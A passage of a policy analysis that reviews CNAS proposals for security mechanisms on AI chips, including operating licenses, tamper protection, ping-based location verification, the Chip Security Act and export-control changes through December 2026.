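The other proposal is an offline license that authorizes a fixed amount of work rather than a period of use. The chip counts its operations, or some other measure such as data sent to memory, and slows down or stops when the license is used up. The owner knows in advance how much work a license covers and has to get a new one when it runs out, and the issuer can then insist on the latest security patches. CNAS says that it does not advocate shutting chips down remotely at will. The difference is fairly small,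 since an issuer who declines to renew a license shuts the chip down after a delay that depends on the size of the license. CNAS's suggestion that several governments and companies might have to approve each license would do more to prevent abuse.

Chip companies would have to do most of the development, and CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to reward them with market access instead of money. In the January 2024 report, it called this an "advance export market commitment", after governments' promises to buy a vaccine if someone develops it. For example, if chips had specified security features, Commerce might promise not to extend controls to new countries, or to treat sales to lower-risk customers in China more leniently.

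The December paper turned this into conditional export licensing. For countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, BIS would presume approval for chips with secure location verification and denial for chips without it. CNAS notes that approval was already the presumption for those countries, so in this example a company would have to add the feature just to keep the access it had. That might well motivate companies more than a reward would, but it is harsher than the word "incentivize" suggests.

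### Objections

CNAS concedes that existing security features are weak against someone who physically holds the chip. Manufacturers designed them mainly to protect customers' data in shared data centers, where the owner of the hardware is not usually the attacker. CNAS argues that even an imperfect enclosure can deter attackers if breaking into it is expensive or likely to destroy the chip.

Tamper protection for AI chips is a reasonable idea, but hard to engineer. According to O'Gara and colleagues, much of the research on it concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release a lot of heat while still keeping attackers out. False alarms would also be a nuisance in large clusters. If each chip's enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have nearly three a day.

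Ansari argues that the standard should depend on the attacker. Protection is strong enough against commercial cheats and most criminal groups if breaking it costs more than complying. A state could break into individual chips, but doing so thousands of times would be uneconomic. The bigger worry with states is that they might compromise a chip during design or manufacturing. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available countermeasures and found that no single one gives enough protection.

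Critics also worry about privacy, and the Clipper chip is a precedent for their concern. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s with a back door that gave government agencies access to people's communications. The chip also had security weaknesses and was never widely adopted. CNAS contrasts it with Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, which helps deter theft by allowing only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. CNAS wants HEMs to resemble the Enclave. They would need no secret monitoring, and owners would disclose only the facts that a rule required.

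The comparison with the Secure Enclave is fair on privacy, since neither attestation nor a license requires anyone to read the owner's data. It is less reassuring about control, because the Secure Enclave mostly serves the person who bought the phone, while an operating license is meant to let someone else stop the buyer from using the chip. The buyer also has to trust the manufacturer that the chip contains no back door. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, calls this problem of auditing the hardware the biggest problem for TEEs.

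The commercial objection is that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. CNAS thinks the features would protect sales, because the alternative is wider bans. That argument works for buyers whom BIS would otherwise refuse, since a restricted chip is better than none, but buyers who can import chips freely today would give the United States some control over their data centers and get nothing in return. Ansari expects chip-importing countries to resist on grounds of sovereignty. They may also suspect protectionism, since some policymakers have proposed using "trusted" semiconductors as a trade remedy, according to CSIS's *Trusted Chips*. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several states could share control over the rules on a chip. That would suit a treaty better than an export control, which the United States imposes unilaterally.

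Finally, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that existing chips will keep running for years outside any such system, although their share of the total will shrink as new ones spread. CNAS's early firmware licenses would reach some of them, but only if the owners install the update, and owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to. HEMs probably can't control the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI believes had reached China by the end of 2025. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that delay is harmful because manufacturers are making more and more chips without the features.

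### Designs since 2024

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, or speculative. Ansari rated none of the mechanisms that CNAS described for limiting a chip's use from within as deployable now or near-term.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Near-term with existing commercial TEEs; requires R&D for use against states | Designed for cloud customers, not hostile owners |
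| TEE reports on workloads | Requires R&D | Must cover whole clusters of chips |
| Metering | Requires R&D | Existing counters are for debugging, not security |
| Operating licenses in hardware | Requires R&D | New chips take years to design and spread |
| Link limits | Speculative on the chip; near-term with outside equipment | Newer training methods need less communication |

The ratings support CNAS's claim that the groundwork for attestation was already in place. They fit less well with its view that moderate effort could probably close the remaining gaps, since a mechanism at Ansari's third step is plausible but has no working prototype. Link limits have held up least well. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralized training to weaken licensing and location checks less than link limits, because those checks don't depend on how developers connect their chips.

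Petrie's off-switch design addresses a weakness in CNAS's architecture, which relies on one security module. Petrie would scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each controlling a small but essential operation. A block has no allowance when the chip powers on. To get one, it generates a random number and receives a license valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old license. Each operation uses up a little of the allowance, and the block stops working when it reaches zero. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. With 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Ansari thinks that budget is tight once the blocks have proper defenses of their own. The design exists only on paper, and it requires new chips.

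Petrie and colleagues, including Aarne, proposed a different approach called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. They would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could attest to what the chip has done or enforce rules on it, and could block the chip if the owner missed an update, due perhaps every three months. If someone broke into the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys.

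In the original version of this idea, the device would enforce the rules by itself, and no authority would need to know where it was or who owned it. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. They expect that early versions will be less secure, that high physical security could take several years, and that occasional inspections and a registry of owners will be necessary. CNAS was therefore right that chips would need outside support, but tamper-proofing seems unlikely to reduce the need for inspections soon, as CNAS had hoped it would.

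Some of the newest work concerns the last step, how a chip limits its own performance. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran AI workloads. Cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by as much as 80 percent, and the extra circuitry was negligible. They aimed to restrain a misbehaving AI model, but a chip with an expired license could slow down in the same way instead of shutting off. The simulation supports CNAS's assumption that limits can be cheap to build. It offers little evidence about smuggling, because Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the hardware.

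Another line of research doesn't require new chips. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that could in principle be assembled from off-the-shelf parts and added to existing data centers. The equipment doesn't rely solely on the chip's own security features, but it needs guards, access controls and inspectors to make sure it is wired correctly. This could work for a data center whose owner has agreed to inspections, but it would not help BIS with undeclared, smuggled H100s.

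## Which recommendations became policy, and does location verification work?

Location verification has come closer to becoming law than any other measure CNAS proposed. In their June 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist favored a version that measures how long a chip takes to answer a ping, a short message sent over the internet.

### How a ping limits where a chip can be

A trusted server in a known place, which specialists call a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and notes how long the exchange took. No signal outruns light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a round trip of t milliseconds sets a maximum distance d:

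d = 300 × t / 2

If a chip that should be in Malaysia responds to a signal from a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km of the server, because the signal can't make the round trip faster than light. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the mainland beyond it. Light covers only about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the signal travels through fiber, the chip is within 1,000 km.

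An owner can easily delay a chip's replies, but that only increases the chip's maximum possible distance. The owner cannot make a reply from Shenzhen reach Singapore faster than light. But if the owner copied the chip's key to a computer in Malaysia, that computer could sign for the chip and answer promptly while the chip was in China. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer, but not from signing a new one with a copied key. The scheme therefore still depends on the chip's tamper protection, which CNAS considered weak against an owner with physical access.

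IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains why GPS would be worse. GPS can be accurate to a few meters, but data centers tend to block the signal, and researchers built a device for about $200 that fakes it.

### Where the timing falls short

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. Even with no other delays, that takes about 55 milliseconds each way in fiber. Light in a vacuum would travel about 16,600 km in that time, so the delay would show only that the sender was within that distance of the server.

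This leads to false alarms, in which an honest owner's chip answers too slowly to prove that it is where it should be. IAPS experimented with real ping times and thought this might happen in more than half of cases under the vacuum limit. The fiber limit gives a chip 10 milliseconds instead of 6.7 to prove that it is within 1,000 km, but a smuggler with a radio or satellite link faster than fiber might then beat the test. Because congestion only adds delay, a server can reduce its effect by sending many pings and keeping the fastest reply. Delays from roundabout routes are harder to fix and may require landmarks close to the data centers.

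The closer a chip is to China, the faster it must respond to prove it is outside the country. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao, so a chip in Seoul would have to respond to a local landmark within 4 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao, even if signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. CSET, the Georgetown center where Feldgoise works, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to identify a building.

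A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, so in practice the system would produce a list of chips that stopped responding. Grunewald and Fist wanted owners to verify each chip within a month of shipping and regularly afterwards, and wanted the chip company to investigate and tell BIS whenever a notable batch went missing. The 2,400 H100s that stayed in Malaysia for some weeks might have passed the initial check and failed a later one. They would have been in China by then, but BIS would have had a lead within weeks or months.

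The cost of location verification looks modest, though the estimates differ. IAPS expected that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes another estimate to IAPS, of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Using existing cloud servers instead of new ones could explain some of the difference, since a demonstration on H100s used Google's. Even the highest figure is close to what CNAS expected its 2023 inspection program to cost.

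### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a House version. The bill would have required location verification on controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In its July AI Action Plan, the White House told the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features".

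The bill came out a month before Grunewald and Fist's 2025 paper, which cites it, so that paper did not inspire it, but the December 2024 paper could have. Tao Burga, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. He was apparently part of the debate, but that is not evidence that he or CNAS shaped the bill.

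The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Its main provisions, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. A year seems realistic, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several methods that could be ready in about that time.

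Rehman, who admits to having no legal background, objects that periodic audits need not be random or unannounced, so owners could prepare for them. This is a good objection, given that stickers were allegedly switched before an inspection in the Super Micro case.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that same month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Untested" was only partly right. According to FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, a few generalist software engineers had built a working prototype for the H100 in a few weeks. But nobody had tried the method on hundreds of thousands of chips with hostile owners, and a prototype can't show how well it would work under those conditions.

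Foster says that Nvidia took a different view in private. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. He recalled that in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded to the bill's requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, and Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so this is one interested party's recollection.

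Nvidia's next step made his account more believable. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to monitor their chips across data centers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia expanded its export compliance program, and Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

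The requirement could make it harder to smuggle chips through cloud companies. But Grunewald and Fist thought shell companies were the more important route, and a rule for neoclouds won't apply to a shell company that doesn't claim to be a neocloud.

Supporters meanwhile tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on this effort, which also included two other export control bills. In November, news reports alleged that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates thought the allegations made the chip measures more likely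 to pass.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of December 4, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law, because the leaders had not released the final defense package.

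### CSET's comparison of methods

Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues published the most thorough comparison of tracking methods in October 2026. He told Tavenner that they assessed five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

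CSET judged mail-in inspections, the low-cost option in CNAS's 2023 plan, insufficiently secure. CNAS had relied on short deadlines to prevent cheating, which seems a weak safeguard against a smuggler who keeps a few chips within easy reach of a courier.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating for each what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario. The result therefore doesn't depend much on a particular guess about costs or smuggling, although it still depends on the model behind the scenarios. It supports CNAS's shift from recommending inspections in 2023 to recommending software in 2025. Feldgoise still sees "serious limitations" in ping checks and wants inspectors to follow up on the leads these checks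 produce.

CSET recommends that BIS accept any method that meets all four criteria. The Chip Security Act is less strict. According to Faisal, Commerce could require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and CSET found that inventory tools are not secure enough. Commerce could therefore carry out the law with a method that a determined smuggler can fool.

### The case against tracking

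Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The feasibility argument is weak against pings, because BIS needs only an occasional reply from each chip. The argument about context is much stronger, because a Chinese company can rent chips that stay in an approved data center and pass every location check.

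Critics also expect tracking to damage trust in American chips. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's products, and Nvidia responded publicly that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors. Ping checks need neither, but foreign customers who already suspect American surveillance may not care about the distinction. Transformer reports the worry that these customers would turn to Huawei, but notes that Huawei's chips were far behind in quality and scale. A large shift to Huawei is therefore unlikely for now, though the risk will grow if Huawei catches up.

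### The other recommendations

| Recommendation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip registry with random inspections (2023) | Not adopted as proposed in the Chip Security Act, which allows periodic audits and inventories |
| Notice to BIS of large transfers (2025) | Partly reflected in the 2025 bill, which covered suspected diversion only |
| Stricter customer checks (2023 and 2025) | Partly adopted by Nvidia in November 2026 |
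| Bigger BIS budget (2023 and 2025) | Requested by the White House; final outcome unclear |
| Whistleblower rewards (2025) | Proposed in a Senate bill; outcome unclear |
| Interagency group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (2024) | Unclear |

Grunewald and Fist designed the notification rule so that BIS could introduce it with its existing budget and powers, and they drafted the regulatory text. Companies would have a month to report a large transfer. BIS could then notice a suspicious pattern of sales before anyone had evidence of a crime. The Chip Security Act requires exporters to report only after they have credible evidence of diversion, so it would do much less to fill the gap in BIS's records.

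They urged Congress to grant the White House's 2026 budget request of $313 million, up from $191 million. The White House had already made the request, so an increase would not by itself be evidence of CNAS's influence. Staff shortages persisted. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) describes an April 2026 Bloomberg report on shortages and licensing delays at BIS.

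Senators had also introduced a whistleblower bill in April 2025, two months before the paper. Grunewald and Fist supported its approach, which follows a Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. They went further and proposed letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

CNAS's January 2024 report called for the interagency group to get security features built into all controlled data center chips. It also proposed operating licenses, which Congress may yet consider, since Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced chips.

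Neither the committee text that Rehman quotes nor the Action Plan's line on location verification credits CNAS. This is weak evidence that CNAS had no influence, because bills and plans seldom cite the research behind them.

### Export policy changes direction

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and limited how many chips many countries could buy. Some buyers could get a bulk authorization, but only if they could verify that the chips stayed in the intended country. BIS named delay-based checks as one way to do this, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. This condition closely resembled CNAS's proposal to make licenses easier to get for chips with location verification, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence because CNAS had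 published the proposal only weeks earlier, when the rule was probably almost finished.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. This removed that incentive for buyers to verify locations, along with the planned limits on sales to countries such as Malaysia. It also strengthened the case for checking on chips after export, since fewer controls would apply before it.

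That case weakened in January 2026, when BIS began reviewing sales to China of the H200, an H100 with more memory, case by case instead of presuming denial. If a Chinese company can buy H200s legally, stopping a smuggled H100 achieves much less. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment had warned in 2025 that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips.

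The incentive to smuggle remained, however, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were still off limits. By December 2026 Nvidia had also stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal. Congress was moving toward tighter controls as well. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills accompanying the Chip Security Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

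The AI Overwatch Act also addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers, which location checks can't detect. Commerce has started to act on this too, releasing an interim final rule in November 2026 to close what Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls a loophole. Martin reports that new Commerce rules on remote access to AI servers cover countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Fist, Heim and Schneider had warned about such access more than three years earlier.
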